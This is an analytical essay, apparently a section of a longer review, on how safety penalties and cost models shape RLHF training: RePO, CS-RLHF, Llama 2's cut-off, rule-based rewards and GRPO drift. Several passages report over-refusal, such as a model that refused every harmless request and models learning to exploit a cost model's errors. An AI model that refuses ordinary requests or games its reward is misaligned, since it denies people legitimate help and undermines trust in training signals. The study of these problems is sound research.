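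For Alpaca-7B, λ could range from 1 to 15, with α set to 0.1. The untrained model's average harm score on the test prompts was +6.24, so the average of max(C, 0) must have been at least that high. If the training prompts were similar, the first update added at least 0.6 to λ, and at that rate λ would go from 1 to 15 in 23 updates. λ rises more slowly as harmful answers become rarer, but it never falls, even if the early violations came from faults that training has since removed.

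RePO divides the weight on helpfulness by 1 + λ only for unsafe answers. When λ is 15, the helpfulness of an unsafe answer has a sixteenth of its normal weight, while the helpfulness of a safe answer keeps its full weight. Safe RLHF also divides by 1 + λ, as Pandit and colleagues note, but it does so for every answer. A high λ in Safe RLHF therefore weakens the training signal that separates a frank safe answer from a vague one. RePO could gain helpfulness just from leaving safe answers at full weight, even without dropping the penalty below the limit.

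The sorting in step 2 also gives the penalty a slightly different shape from λ max(C, 0), because the penalty jumps at the limit instead of rising from zero. The harm advantage in step 3 is the answer's harm score minus the score predicted for that prompt by a separate network, which is trained on both safe and unsafe answers. In the worked example, the four answers about cleaning products have an average harm score of −5.75. With that average as the prediction, and ignoring the division by 1 + λ, the unsafe answer at +3 gets a penalty of 8.75λ, and an answer barely over the limit would get about 5.75λ.

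The effect reverses on a prompt whose answers average +6. An answer at +1 is five points less harmful than expected, so the harm term reinforces it, but the term has no effect on a safe answer to the same prompt. Early in training, RePO can therefore favour mildly harmful answers over safe ones, at least until the expected score comes down. Peng and colleagues sort answers by harm score instead of simply rectifying the harm advantage because an answer can be less harmful than expected and still be harmful.

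### What RePO achieved

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which applies direct preference optimization in separate stages for helpfulness and safety. They tested the methods on Alpaca-7B and Llama 3.2-3B. Changes in helpfulness are relative to each starting model.

| Model and training | Change in helpfulness | Average harm score | Safe, by cost model | Safe, by GPT-4o |
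|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, starting model | – | +6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama 3.2-3B, starting model | – | +7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
| SACPO | +2.90 | +4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

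On Alpaca-7B, RePO scores 1.72 points higher than Safe RLHF on helpfulness. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people would be expected to prefer the more helpful of two answers that far apart about 85 per cent of the time. RePO also produced less than half as many harmful answers as Safe RLHF. On Llama 3.2-3B, SACPO gained more helpfulness than RePO, but nearly half of its answers were still harmful.

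RePO and Safe RLHF trained their models against the same cost model used in the table, so those models could have learned to exploit its mistakes. GPT-4o's ratings are a useful check, although they cover mostly different prompts, and they also put RePO first. But on Alpaca-7B they rank SACPO above Safe RLHF, while the cost model ranks them the other way round. The cost model may have scored the models trained against it too favorably, including RePO's.

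### Did the clipping cause the improvement?

RePO's average harm score on Alpaca-7B was −13.85, lower than Safe RLHF's −12.50, though one might expect safe answers to settle just below the limit if the penalty stops there. Part of this difference comes from the mix of answers, since a model with fewer harmful answers has a lower average even if its safe answers are no safer. If the remaining harmful answers averaged +10 in both models, the safe answers averaged about −14.8 in both. If the harmful answers averaged +5, the safe ones averaged −14.3 under Safe RLHF and −14.6 under RePO.

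On either assumption, RePO's safe answers scored far below the harm limit. The penalty on harmful answers probably put them there. When training makes a harmful answer less likely, the probability it loses goes to other answers. If someone asks for help with a crime, many of those are refusals and warnings, which tend to have very low harm scores. The habit of refusing can also spread to other prompts, because the same network answers all of them. A penalty with no slope below the limit removes one reason for harm scores to keep falling, but they can still fall through these other effects.

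The average harm score is therefore a poor test of whether levelling off works. A better test would compare answers to harmless questions, where a frank answer and a refusal are both acceptable. The rise in RePO's helpfulness score is only indirect evidence that the model did not simply refuse more often.

Peng and colleagues call their comparison with Safe RLHF an ablation, meaning an experiment that changes one component, because they see the rectified penalty as the main difference between the methods. But the methods also differ in how the penalty weight changes, since RePO's never falls and Safe RLHF's multiplier can, and in how they divide by 1 + λ. For Alpaca-7B, the comparison used a Safe RLHF model that Dai and colleagues had already released, so the two models did not come from matched training runs.

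Peng and colleagues trained both versions of Llama 3.2-3B themselves, but they gave RePO a learning rate two and a half times as high. They also kept Safe RLHF's multiplier at or above 1, so the pressure on acceptable answers could not fade even when the model met the constraint. A cleaner experiment would keep RePO's settings and restore only the penalty for outputs below the limit.

The evidence against limiting only the average is fairly strong, since the batch counts show that harmful answers persisted in batches that met the constraint. There is weaker evidence that clipping the penalty below the limit improves helpfulness.

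### CS-RLHF switches off by batch

CS-RLHF, the method of Pandit and colleagues, penalizes harm only when the average harm score J_C exceeds a threshold d, rather than applying the threshold to each answer's score. Its objective is J_R − λ max(J_C − d, 0), where λ is a fixed weight. In training, the algorithm estimates J_C from a small batch, so the harm term applies either to every answer in the batch or to none.

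CS-RLHF applies its penalty based on the average harm score of a batch, so whether an acceptable answer gets a penalty depends on the other answers in its batch. With a limit of 0, a harmless answer at −10 and a harmful one at +5 produce no penalty if they share a batch, but the harmful answer does produce one in a batch of its own. The smaller the batch, the closer CS-RLHF comes to a per-answer penalty, and with one answer per batch the two are the same. The published settings list four answers per device, so the averages may be quite noisy.

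Pandit and colleagues also trained a new cost model on safe and unsafe labels alone, arguing that ranking answers can push safe ones over the limit. Its scores are probabilities of harm, from 0 to 1, and they treat answers below 0.5 as safe. No answer can score below 0, which limits how much a safe answer can offset harmful ones. But if the limit on the average is also 0.5, an answer that scores 0 can still offset one that scores 1, so almost half of the answers could be harmful. The settings list the limit as −0.4 or −0.5. In the printed formula, this would mean that the penalty never switches off, but it is presumably a difference in notation.

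Their main theorem supports the fixed weight. Suppose helpfulness scores never exceed R_max in absolute value, and λ is at least R_max/ε for some allowance ε. Then the best policy under the penalty is at least as helpful as the best policy under a hard constraint, and its average harm score exceeds the limit by at most ε.

The best constrained policy has no penalty, so the best policy under the penalty, whose total is at least as high, must be at least as helpful. It also exceeds the harm limit by at most ε. If it exceeded the limit by more than that, its penalty would be more than λε, which is at least R_max, so its total would be negative. The constrained policy would then have a higher total, which is a contradiction.

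This last step works only if the constrained policy's helpfulness score is at least zero, a condition missing from the theorem. If helpfulness can range from −R_max to R_max, the weight has to be at least 2R_max/ε. That correction is easy, but the published settings are a bigger problem. They clip scores at 50 and set the weight λ to 20. Even under the original theorem, this gives an allowance of 2.5 on a harm scale that runs only from 0 to 1, so it guarantees nothing. An allowance of 0.1 would need a weight of 500.

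Such a weight might reduce helpfulness. When Pandit and colleagues raised λ to 30, all the answers they plotted fell in the safe region, but many borderline-safe answers became much less helpful. They acknowledge that they chose a moderate weight by experiment and did not use R_max.

The theorem also covers only the average. In the worked example with two equally common prompts and a limit of 0, any fixed weight above 1/7 gives the same best policy as the hard constraint, and that policy produces harmful answers five times in seven.

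### Evidence for CS-RLHF

People compared CS-RLHF with Safe RLHF on 1,172 prompts, including some designed to get around a model's safeguards. Counting ties as half a win, CS-RLHF won 54 per cent of the comparisons for helpfulness and 59 per cent for harmlessness. Against SACPO it won 60 per cent for helpfulness and 52 per cent for harmlessness. These modest advantages reflect the new cost model as well as the new penalty.

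Pandit and colleagues separated the effects of the two changes by training models with all four combinations. They had people judge the models' answers to the team's own prompts and to JailbreakBench, a public set of requests for harmful content.

| Cost model | Penalty | Safe, own prompts | Safe and helpful, own prompts | Safe, JailbreakBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe RLHF | Moving multiplier | 64.0% | 59.2% | 57.0% |
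| Safe RLHF | Rectified average | 70.3% | 63.0% | 67.5% |
| CS-RLHF | Moving multiplier | 75.3% | 65.6% | 71.0% |
| CS-RLHF | Rectified average | 93.6% | 90.3% | 91.5% |

With Safe RLHF's cost model, the new penalty raised the share of safe answers by 6 percentage points on the paper's own prompts and by about 10 on JailbreakBench. With the new cost model, the gains were 18 and 20 points, respectively. The pattern on JailbreakBench was similar when WildGuard, a separate safety classifier, judged the answers. The new penalty evidently helps more when the cost model's scores are better.

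This comparison is better controlled than RePO's, but the new penalty also replaces a moving weight with a fixed one. While the average is above the limit, both methods penalize every answer in proportion to its harm score, so CS-RLHF may have done better simply because its weight was higher then. The new cost model also replaced an open-ended scale with one that stops at 0, which changed the shape of the penalty as well as the accuracy of the scores.

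Pandit and colleagues used a per-answer penalty when choosing among finished answers. For each of 80 prompts, they generated ten answers and selected the one with the highest R − λ max(C − d, 0), where R is the helpfulness score, C is the harm score, d is the harm limit and λ is the penalty weight. Answers within the limit therefore competed only on helpfulness. An expert judged 73 of the 80 selected answers from CS-RLHF both safe and helpful, compared with 44 from Safe RLHF. The underlying language models differed, so the gap cannot be attributed to the selection rule alone.

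### Llama 2's cut-off

Meta trained its Llama 2 chat models, released in 2023, with separate reward models for helpfulness and safety. Both gave scores from 0 to 1, with higher safety scores for safer answers. An answer's reward was its safety score if Meta had tagged the prompt as likely to produce an unsafe answer or if that score was below 0.15. Otherwise, the reward was its helpfulness score.

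On untagged prompts, this rule switches the penalty on or off for each answer. Once the penalty is off, raising the safety score from 0.2 to 0.9 does not increase the reward. The cut-off was lenient. On Meta's safety test set, 89 per cent of the answers it flagged were unsafe, but it caught only 55 per cent of all the unsafe answers. The rule can also give a less safe answer a higher reward than a perfectly safe one. An answer with a safety score of 0.14 gets a reward of 0.14, while a perfectly safe answer with a helpfulness score of 0.05 gets 0.05.

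On tagged prompts, the reward depended only on the safety score, however high it was, and not on helpfulness. Meta then applied the logit function, ln(p/(1 − p)), which reverses the sigmoid and so removes the flattening near the maximum score of 1. Raising the safety score from 0.5 to 0.9 adds 2.2 points to the reward, and raising it from 0.99 to 0.999 adds 2.3.

Meta also whitened the scores, which normally means subtracting their average and dividing by their standard deviation, to make training more stable and to balance the reward against the KL penalty. But whitening magnifies small differences when scores are close together. Four answers with safety scores of 0.97, 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995 get rewards of about −1.2, −0.6, +0.4 and +1.4. Meta used batches of 512 answers, and the effect would be weaker in a batch that mixed safe and unsafe answers. It would grow as training made the answers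 more uniformly safe.

The cut-off therefore applied only to prompts where Meta expected little danger. On the prompts most likely to lead to harm, training kept rewarding safer answers, however safe they already were.

### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

A score made up of simple yes-or-no judgements levels off more reliably, as long as nobody stretches it afterwards. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, broke OpenAI's example policies into statements about an answer, such as that it contains an apology, criticises the user or includes disallowed content. A grading model estimates the probability that each statement is true. It also helps place the answer in five broader classes, from ideal to disallowed. The total reward is

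R_total = R + Σ wᵢφᵢ

where R is the helpfulness score, φᵢ is one of these probabilities and wᵢ is its weight. Because every probability lies between 0 and 1, the rules can add or subtract only a limited amount. Once the grader is certain that an answer contains nothing disallowed, the answer cannot earn more by being even more cautious.

The fitting procedure sets the weights by minimizing max(0, 1 + R_total(worse) − R_total(better)) across ranked pairs of answers. This loss reaches zero for a pair once the better answer leads by one point. Suppose the helpfulness model rates a disallowed answer three points above a proper refusal. The rules then have to raise the refusal by four points relative to the disallowed answer, and raising it further doesn't reduce the loss. The developer doesn't have to guess how to weigh harm against helpfulness, because the desired ranking determines the weights.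 The rules also rank refusals below real answers on harmless prompts, so they penalize excessive caution directly.

Mu and colleagues compared three models of roughly GPT-4's size. They trained one only for helpfulness, another also on safety comparisons from human annotators, and the third with the rules. Researchers on the team judged the answers without knowing which model had produced them. The F1 score in the table combines the two columns before it. The last column comes from an automatic test on 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations.

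| Training | No disallowed content | Did not over-refuse | F1 | No disallowed content, real unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 | 69.3% |
| Human safety data | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 | 99.8% |
| Rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 | 96.0% |

The rules gave nearly all the safety of the human data with far fewer refusals of harmless requests. Their F1 is only slightly higher than the helpfulness-only model's, but the last column shows a large difference in safety.

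Mu and colleagues also tried weights set by hand, from +1 for an ideal answer to −1 for a disallowed one, and then multiplied them all by ten. Two column headings in their appendix appear to be swapped. With the headings corrected to match the text, the larger weights raised the share of answers without disallowed content from 96.2 to 98.6 per cent and lowered the share of harmless requests that the model answered from 90.3 to 87.7 per cent, a small loss for a tenfold increase. In the worked example, by contrast, raising a linear penalty's weight from 0.5 to 5 changes the best answer from the frank one to the refusal.

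An early failure in the same project shows that levelling off the penalty is not enough. The first model trained with human safety data refused every harmless request in the test. Too few of the comparisons for such requests ranked a real answer above a refusal, so the reward model gave refusals almost the same score as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues corrected the data before training the model in the table. A penalty that stops at the limit relies on the helpfulness score to rank the acceptable answers, so it can do little good if that score barely distinguishes an answer from a refusal.

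### Safe-completions and later methods

OpenAI used safe-completions in all of its GPT-5 models. The reward is a helpfulness score h multiplied by a safety score s, which is 0 for severe violations and between 0 and 1 for borderline ones.

Multiplying the safety and helpfulness scores limits how much helpfulness can offset a violation. A violating answer with safety score s outscores a compliant answer with helpfulness h only if its own helpfulness is above h/s. Since helpfulness cannot exceed 1, a compliant answer with a helpfulness score of 0.8 beats every answer with a safety score below 0.8. A mild violation can still win, since an answer with a safety score of 0.9 and a helpfulness score of 0.95 gets 0.855. The protection is much weaker if the best compliant answer is a bare refusal with a helpfulness score of 0.2, because a fully helpful answer with a safety score of 0.5 then wins.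 It therefore matters that OpenAI's helpfulness score also rewards refusals that include an explanation and offer alternatives.

Yuan and colleagues tested the method by training two versions of a model similar to OpenAI's o4-mini, one to comply or refuse and the other to give safe-completions. On about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version was safer on dual-use requests, which could serve either legitimate or harmful purposes, and about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Among safe answers, those from the safe-completion version were slightly more helpful on benign and dual-use requests, and scored more than one point out of four higher on malicious ones. The larger gain is partly due to the rubric, which gives a bare refusal the lowest mark and safety advice or alternatives higher marks.

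Human reviewers, who did not see OpenAI's policy, compared the two versions on 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour. They rated 90 per cent of the safe-completion answers safe, against 87 per cent for the other version. The share of clearly unsafe answers was a third lower for the safe-completion version. Reviewers found the safe-completion answer more helpful 53 per cent of the time and the other answer more helpful 30 per cent of the time. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the two versions scored equally on safety in automatic grading, and the safe-completion version scored about half a point higher on helpfulness.

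These results support judging the answer instead of guessing the user's intent, but they don't show that a levelled-off penalty works better than a linear one. The two versions differed in their example answers as well as their rewards, and the baseline's reward was for refusing correctly, not for lowering a harm score.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) describes a growing body of work on safe but informative answers. Some newer rewards treat safety as a category, so a safe answer earns nothing extra for being further from harm. In *Adaptive and Explicit safe* (2026), a safe answer from a reasoning model gets a fixed reward, or a higher one if the model first triggered an explicit safety check. A higher-quality check can raise the reward further.

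*AUDITPLAN* (2026) has the model commit to a plan before it answers. A safe answer gets a base reward of +2 if the plan is correct and −0.5 if it is wrong, so that a model cannot do well by refusing without recognising the threat. An unsafe answer gets −2 if the plan is correct and 0 if it is wrong. When the plan is wrong, the base reward is therefore higher for an unsafe answer than for a safe one, and a separate safety term has to offset the difference.

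Developers still have to choose weights when they add several scores. *SAVeR²* (2026) combines a main safety reward with weighted scores for non-maliciousness, consistency and usefulness. When one of those three weights was four times as large as the other two, training became unstable and the final results were worse.

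## How much do harm scores tell us about outputs that are already acceptable?

Harm scores separate safe answers from unsafe ones fairly well, but they are a poor guide to which of two safe answers is less harmful. The most direct evidence comes from Meta's safety reward model for Llama 2. Its scores matched annotators' preferences 94.3 per cent of the time when one answer was safe and the other unsafe, but only 56.9 per cent of the time when both were safe, compared with 50 per cent for random guessing. A linear penalty rewards a reduction in the harm score at the same rate in both cases.

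### Noise, bias and relative scores

Random label noise is the part of a label that would change if someone else had assigned it, or if the same person had assigned it on another day. These errors go in both directions, so they tend to cancel out as developers collect more labels.

Systematic bias recurs whenever a particular feature is present. If a cost model raises the harm score of any answer containing the word "dangerous", it will overstate the harm of warnings that use the word, and more labels from people with the same bias won't correct this.

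Relative scoring causes problems even when every label is correct. A comparison records only which of two answers is worse, not how much worse it is or whether either is bad enough to matter.

### Why a cost model spreads safe answers apart

For each pair of answers, the cost model of Dai and colleagues is trained to minimise

−log σ(C_worse − C_better) − log σ(s_worse C_worse) − log σ(s_better C_better)

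Here C is an answer's harm score, and s is +1 if annotators labelled the answer harmful and −1 if they labelled it safe. The first term is the Bradley–Terry comparison, which shrinks as the gap between the two scores grows. The other two terms use the safety labels to push the scores of harmful answers above 0 and those of safe answers below 0.

The first term pushes the scores of two answers apart even when both are safe. The strength of the push is 1 − σ(gap), which is 0.5 when the scores are equal, 0.12 when they are two points apart and 0.02 when they are four points apart. The push never reaches zero and the formula has no term for a tie, so one harmless answer has to score worse than the other.

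The size of the gap reflects how consistently people rank the pair. The Bradley–Terry gap is 0.4 points if 60 per cent of people think answer A is more harmful than answer B, and 4.6 points if 99 per cent do. If nearly everyone ranked a frank answer about cleaning products as slightly more harmful than a refusal, the gap would be large even if neither answer would hurt anybody.

Pandit and colleagues make a stronger claim, that ranking can push a safe answer over the limit. In their example, five responses to one prompt give ten comparisons but only five safety labels. They fix the safest answer's score at −0.9 and assume that every comparison ranks a second safe answer as more harmful. The second answer's score C₂ settles where the push from the labels equals the push from the comparisons:

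σ(C₂) = (10/5) × (1 − σ(C₂ + 0.9))

The solution is about 0.1, so an answer that annotators labelled safe gets a harmful score.

This result depends on having twice as many comparisons as labels. In Dai and colleagues' published formula, every comparison includes label terms for both answers, so ten comparisons come with ten label terms for the second answer. The factor of 10/5 becomes 1, and C₂ settles at −0.45, halfway between the safer answer and the limit. The example also keeps the safer answer's score fixed. If both scores can move, the cost model can satisfy all the comparisons and labels by lowering both scores, with the safer answer's score lowered further. The example therefore shows that this formula must spread out the scores of safe answers, but not that it misclassifies them.

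Rankings do contain useful information. Ji and colleagues tried replacing their cost model, which learned from rankings, with 14 classifiers, one for each category of harm. With the cost model, GPT-4 judged the trained model less harmful than Alpaca-7B in 82.6 per cent of comparisons. The figure was 64.5 per cent when the cost was the highest of the 14 classifiers' probabilities, and 59.1 per cent when it was their average. Dai and colleagues also found that a safety classifier reduced harm less than their cost model did.

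It's unclear whether the rankings between safe answers were the useful ones. About half of Alpaca-7B's answers were harmful to begin with, and training can use a ranking of two harmful answers to move the model toward the less harmful one. The average of 14 probabilities is also a weak baseline, since an answer that is certainly harmful in one category and harmless in the rest scores only 1/14. Refitting the cost model without the comparisons between safe answers would be a better test.

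### How often people agree

People agree much more often about whether an answer is safe than about which of two answers is safer. Learned models are also more accurate at the first judgment than the second.

| Measurement | Safe or unsafe | Which of two is less harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators, Ji and colleagues | 81.7% | 60.9% |
| Cost model accuracy over three rounds, Dai and colleagues | 84.5–95.6% | 74.2–76.1% |
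| Llama 2 safety reward model accuracy | 94.3% (one safe, one unsafe) | 56.9% (both safe) |

The left-hand column concerns the boundary between acceptable and harmful outputs. In the right-hand column, only the Llama 2 figure is limited to acceptable answers, because the others also include pairs with at least one harmful answer.

Some of the agreement in the first row is due to chance. Two people labelling at random, in the same proportions as the annotators, would agree about 51 per cent of the time on safety and 50 per cent on rankings. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the annotators reached about 0.63 for safety labels but only 0.22 for rankings. Ji and colleagues also required annotators to rank every safe answer above every unsafe one, which should make pairs with one of each the easiest to agree on. Agreement on pairs of safe answers is therefore probably below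 the overall 60.9 per cent, though the paper does not report it separately.

Dai and colleagues report 66.5 per cent agreement on safety and 69.0 per cent on helpfulness. When annotators had to combine the two into a single preference, agreement fell to 61.7 per cent. Separating harm from helpfulness evidently removes some confusion, but annotators still disagree a lot about harm.

Meta's safety model was less accurate when annotators only slightly preferred one answer to the other. Its accuracy fell from 94.3 per cent on pairs where they rated one answer "significantly better" to 55.3 per cent where they chose "negligibly better" or were unsure. Adding safety labels to the model's training helped it detect unsafe answers much more than it helped it rank safe ones. The share of unsafe answers it caught, using a cut-off of 0.5, rose from 73.0 to 90.4 per cent, while its accuracy on pairs of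 safe answers rose only from 56.0 to 56.9 per cent.

Preferences between safe answers may not be about harm. Meta found that mixing 10 per cent helpfulness data into the safety model's training helped especially on pairs where both answers were safe. One explanation is that annotators who saw no danger in either answer chose the more helpful one. If so, part of the apparent difference in harm is a difference in quality.

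As the Llama 2 models improved, annotators more often had to choose between two good answers, so the share of comparisons they marked "negligibly better" or unsure rose from one batch to the next. A developer who keeps collecting comparisons from a model that is already safe will probably learn less about harm from each one.

Meta's annotators also agreed more when rating the safety of answers than when comparing answers for overall helpfulness. On Gwet's statistic, which corrects for chance, their agreement on safety ranged from about 0.70 to 0.95 across batches. For helpfulness, three annotators compared answers from two models on a seven-point scale. Their agreement ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 and was lowest when the two models were about equally good. The helpfulness figures are only indirect evidence about harm, but close comparisons of harm should be difficult too.

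Some disagreement between raters is not error, because two people can read an answer carefully and still differ about whether it is offensive. DICES, a dataset of chatbot conversations that Google researchers released in 2023, keeps the individual safety ratings of a large and varied group of people instead of merging them into one label. A single harm score averages over such differences, and collecting more labels would make the average more precise but would not resolve the disagreement.

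An answer can also pass a cut-off and still be unsafe. Llama 2's cut-off had a precision of 0.89 and a recall of 0.55, so it missed 45 per cent of unsafe answers. If the test set had the same share of unsafe answers as Meta's safety data, about 44 per cent, then about 27 per cent of the answers that passed were unsafe. Some score differences among these "acceptable" answers therefore reflected real harm, which is a reason to consider a safety margin.

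### Keywords and automated judges

Pandit and colleagues argue that the Safe RLHF cost model reacts to alarming words rather than to meaning. For example, it gave a harm score of 0.80 to the reply, mentioned earlier, that told a novelist's character to call a locksmith or wait. It gave 0.70 to a reply that refused to help someone get sensitive information from government databases and called social engineering "dangerous and unethical". Experts considered both replies safe.

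Their own cost model, with its limit of 0.5, scored the lock reply at 0.05 and the refusal at 0.35. Both scores are below the limit, but the plain refusal still counts as much more harmful. A linear penalty on these scores would therefore favor the lock reply over the refusal.

These examples are consistent with the keyword explanation but don't prove it. A direct test would be to replace the alarming words, keep the meaning the same, and check whether the score changes.

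Pandit and colleagues also tested the two cost models on answers to 1,000 prompts. Of the answers written by the Safe RLHF language model, their cost model marked 786 as safe, and human experts agreed on 714 of them. The Safe RLHF cost model marked only 94 as safe, and the experts agreed on 86. The Safe RLHF cost model must therefore have rejected at least 628 answers that the experts considered safe. Yet the experts agreed with the two models' safe labels at about the same rate, 91 per cent for Pandit and colleagues' model and 91.5 per cent for the Safe RLHF model.

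The cost models differed even more on XSTest, a public set of 450 prompts that mixes harmful requests with harmless questions containing alarming words. Models earn credit for answering the harmless questions and refusing the harmful requests. Safe RLHF's answers scored 0.89 when judged by humans, 0.91 when judged by Pandit and colleagues' cost model and 0.07 when judged by the Safe RLHF cost model.

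Keyword sensitivity alone may not explain such a low score. In Peng and colleagues' tests, described earlier, the cost model accepted 91 per cent of Safe RLHF's answers, compared with 9 per cent on these 1,000 prompts. The prompts differed, but a mistake in running the model or a shift in its zero point could also have contributed. Shifting the zero point would greatly affect a penalty that levels off at zero, but it wouldn't change the order of the answers.

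All these tests concern the boundary between safe and unsafe answers. The experts judged whether answers were safe and whether they were helpful, but did not rank the safe ones by harm. A cost model's agreement with the experts therefore can't show whether it is right to score one safe answer at 0.05 and another at 0.35.

### What correcting noisy labels does

Cleaner labels can make a trained model much safer, at least when the errors concern whether an answer is safe. In *CleanRM*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) reduced the severity ratings for harmful answers in the PKU-SafeRLHF dataset to two classes. They set aside 5 per cent of the training labels as a clean sample and flipped some of the others, with the chance of a flip varying by answer.

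Their method first trains a network to estimate how likely each label is to be wrong. It does this by matching the corrected labels to the clean sample, taking into account how similar the answers are. It then adjusts the reward model's training loss. Suppose a true label of 1 becomes 0 with probability μ, and a true 0 becomes 1 with probability ν. If ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ are the ordinary losses for labels of 1 and 0, the corrected loss for an observed label of 1 is

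((1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀) / (1 − μ − ν)

With μ = 0.2 and ν = 0.1, this is about 1.29ℓ₁ − 0.29ℓ₀. The formula gives extra weight to the loss for the observed label and subtracts part of the loss for the opposite label. A matching formula applies when the observed label is 0. The result, averaged over the possible flips, equals the loss on the true labels if the estimates of μ and ν are right.

The researchers used the resulting reward models to train two language models, then tested the language models on three sets of prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. An AI judge, DeepSeek-V4 Flash, decided whether each answer was safe.

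| Language model and reward model | HarmBench | FFT | DAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, uncorrected labels | 66.5% | 28.7% | 59.5% |
| Qwen3-8B, CleanRM | 79.4% | 51.5% | 75.0% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, uncorrected labels | 52.2% | 39.9% | 46.3% |
| Llama 3.1-8B, CleanRM | 69.6% | 58.2% | 57.5% |

These are large improvements, but the errors were artificial, and the correction relied on a clean sample from the same source. The judge was also told to count any refusal as safe, and none of the three tests measured helpfulness, so some of the gain could have come from more refusals.

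In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) used a method that ignores suspicious labels instead of correcting for them. It compares each label with the reward model's predictions for similar answers and leaves out the labels that fit worst. The safety gains were smaller. For Qwen2.5-7B, the share of safe answers rose from 72.7 to 74.5 per cent on HarmBench and from 21.7 to 26.8 per cent on FFT.

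The same paper used a program called Cleanlab to estimate how many labels in public datasets are wrong. It flagged 1.4 per cent of the labels in PKU-SafeRLHF, but 39 per cent in HH-RLHF, Anthropic's dataset of preferences about helpfulness and harmlessness. The flagged HH-RLHF labels probably aren't all careless mistakes, because the dataset records which of two answers people preferred, and a poor answer can win if the other was worse. PKU-SafeRLHF could still be biased, because a program that looks for inconsistent labels can miss an error that annotators make consistently.

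Both methods correct two-class labels, so they improve the boundary between the classes. Neither experiment tested whether a reward model became better at ranking answers that were already safe.

### The reliability ratio

The reliability ratio expresses how much of the variation in a score is real. If true harm has a standard deviation of τ among some set of answers, and the score adds independent noise with a standard deviation of ν, the ratio is

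τ² / (τ² + ν²)

(This ν is unrelated to the flip probability above.) The ratio ranges from 0, when all the differences in score are noise, to 1, when they are all real.

Suppose the true harm of the acceptable answers to a prompt has a standard deviation of 0.2, and the noise in their scores has a standard deviation of 0.6. True differences in harm then account for 0.04/(0.04 + 0.36), or 10%, of the variance in scores. A developer generates 16 of these answers and keeps the one with the lowest harm score. The scores have a standard deviation of √0.40, about 0.63. If true harm and noise both follow a normal distribution, the lowest of 16 scores is on average 1.77 standard deviations below the mean. The chosen answer's score is therefore about 1.12 points below average, but its true harm is only about 0.11 points below average, and the other 1.01 points are due to noise.

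The same cost model can be reliable on a more varied set of answers. If the 16 answers ranged from harmless to dangerous, with a true spread of 2, the same noise of 0.6 would give a ratio of 0.92. The lowest-scoring answer would look 3.69 points better than average and actually be 3.38 points better. A cost model can therefore be highly accurate overall but very inaccurate among acceptable answers, where the true differences are small.

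With normal distributions, a ratio of 0.1 means that the scores put two answers in the correct order about 60 per cent of the time. Meta's figure for pairs of safe answers is close to that, at 56.9 per cent, but it measures the model's agreement with annotators, who also make errors. If the annotators made no errors, the model's ratio would be about 0.05. If they were as reliable as the 60.9 per cent agreement in Ji and colleagues' data implies, their ratio would be about 0.34 and the model's about 0.14. If they were less reliable than that, the model's ratio would be higher. These rough estimates assume that the model's errors are independent of the annotators' and that the annotators were judging harm, but they make the invented figure of 0.1 look plausible.

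Averaging ratings can raise the ratio if their errors are independent. In the example, averaging nine such ratings per answer would cut the noise from 0.6 to 0.2 and raise the ratio from 0.1 to 0.5. Running one fixed cost model nine times on the same answer does not help, because it normally returns the same score each time. If that model scores a particular phrase too favourably, the error therefore persists throughout training, and the language model can learn to use the phrase.

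## What does training do with harm differences that are mostly noise?

Training reinforces an answer that scored better by luck just as strongly as one that really is better. This causes drift, a change in a model's behaviour that isn't justified by any real difference in quality or harm. For example, a language model might learn to open every answer about household chemicals with the same sentence because the cost model gave such answers slightly lower harm scores, even though the sentence makes them neither safer nor more useful.

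The amount of drift depends on whether the cost model's errors repeat and on how the training algorithm scales score differences before using them. Experiments on these questions used scores for general quality, correct mathematics, puzzles or safe driving. None isolated a harm score, so applying their results to harm penalties requires reasoning from how the algorithms work.

### Wandering and steady drift

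If the cost model's errors about the opening sentence are random, they make the model more likely to write the sentence in some updates and less likely in others. After N updates, their typical net effect is √N times the effect of a single error, compared with N times if the errors consistently favour the sentence.

Over many updates, a small bias therefore overtakes much larger noise. If the random pushes have a typical size of 1 and the bias adds 0.1 each time, the bias is hard to detect in any single update. After 100 updates, the noise and the bias have each moved the model by about 10 units. After 10,000, the noise has moved it by about 100 and the bias by 1,000. Larger batches reduce the noise but not the bias.

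Random wandering could still make a model lose one of two equally good ways of answering, even if the cost model favoured neither. The loss can last because once a way of answering becomes rare, the model seldom produces it in training, so training has few chances to reinforce it again. Biologists call a similar process genetic drift, in which genes disappear from small populations by chance.

With a linear harm penalty, both kinds of error affect the reward for every acceptable answer. A rectified penalty removes their effect when an answer's harm score is below the limit, but errors in the helpfulness score still affect the reward.

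### Why GRPO makes small differences full size

Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, is a widely used algorithm that takes the average score of a group of answers to the same prompt as its baseline. It then divides by the group's standard deviation:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

This is the whitening that Meta used for Llama 2, applied to each prompt's answers separately instead of to a whole batch. It removes any information about how large the differences were.

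Suppose seven of eight answers get the same score and one scores higher by d. The leading answer is 7d/8 above the average, and the others are d/8 below it. Dividing these distances by the standard deviation, d/√8, cancels d. The leading answer therefore gets an advantage of 2.47 and the others get −0.35, whether the gap is 10 points or a hundredth of a point. (These figures use the standard deviation that divides by n − 1. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, divide by n, which gives 2.65 and −0.38.) *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two answers, the division leaves only the sign of the difference.

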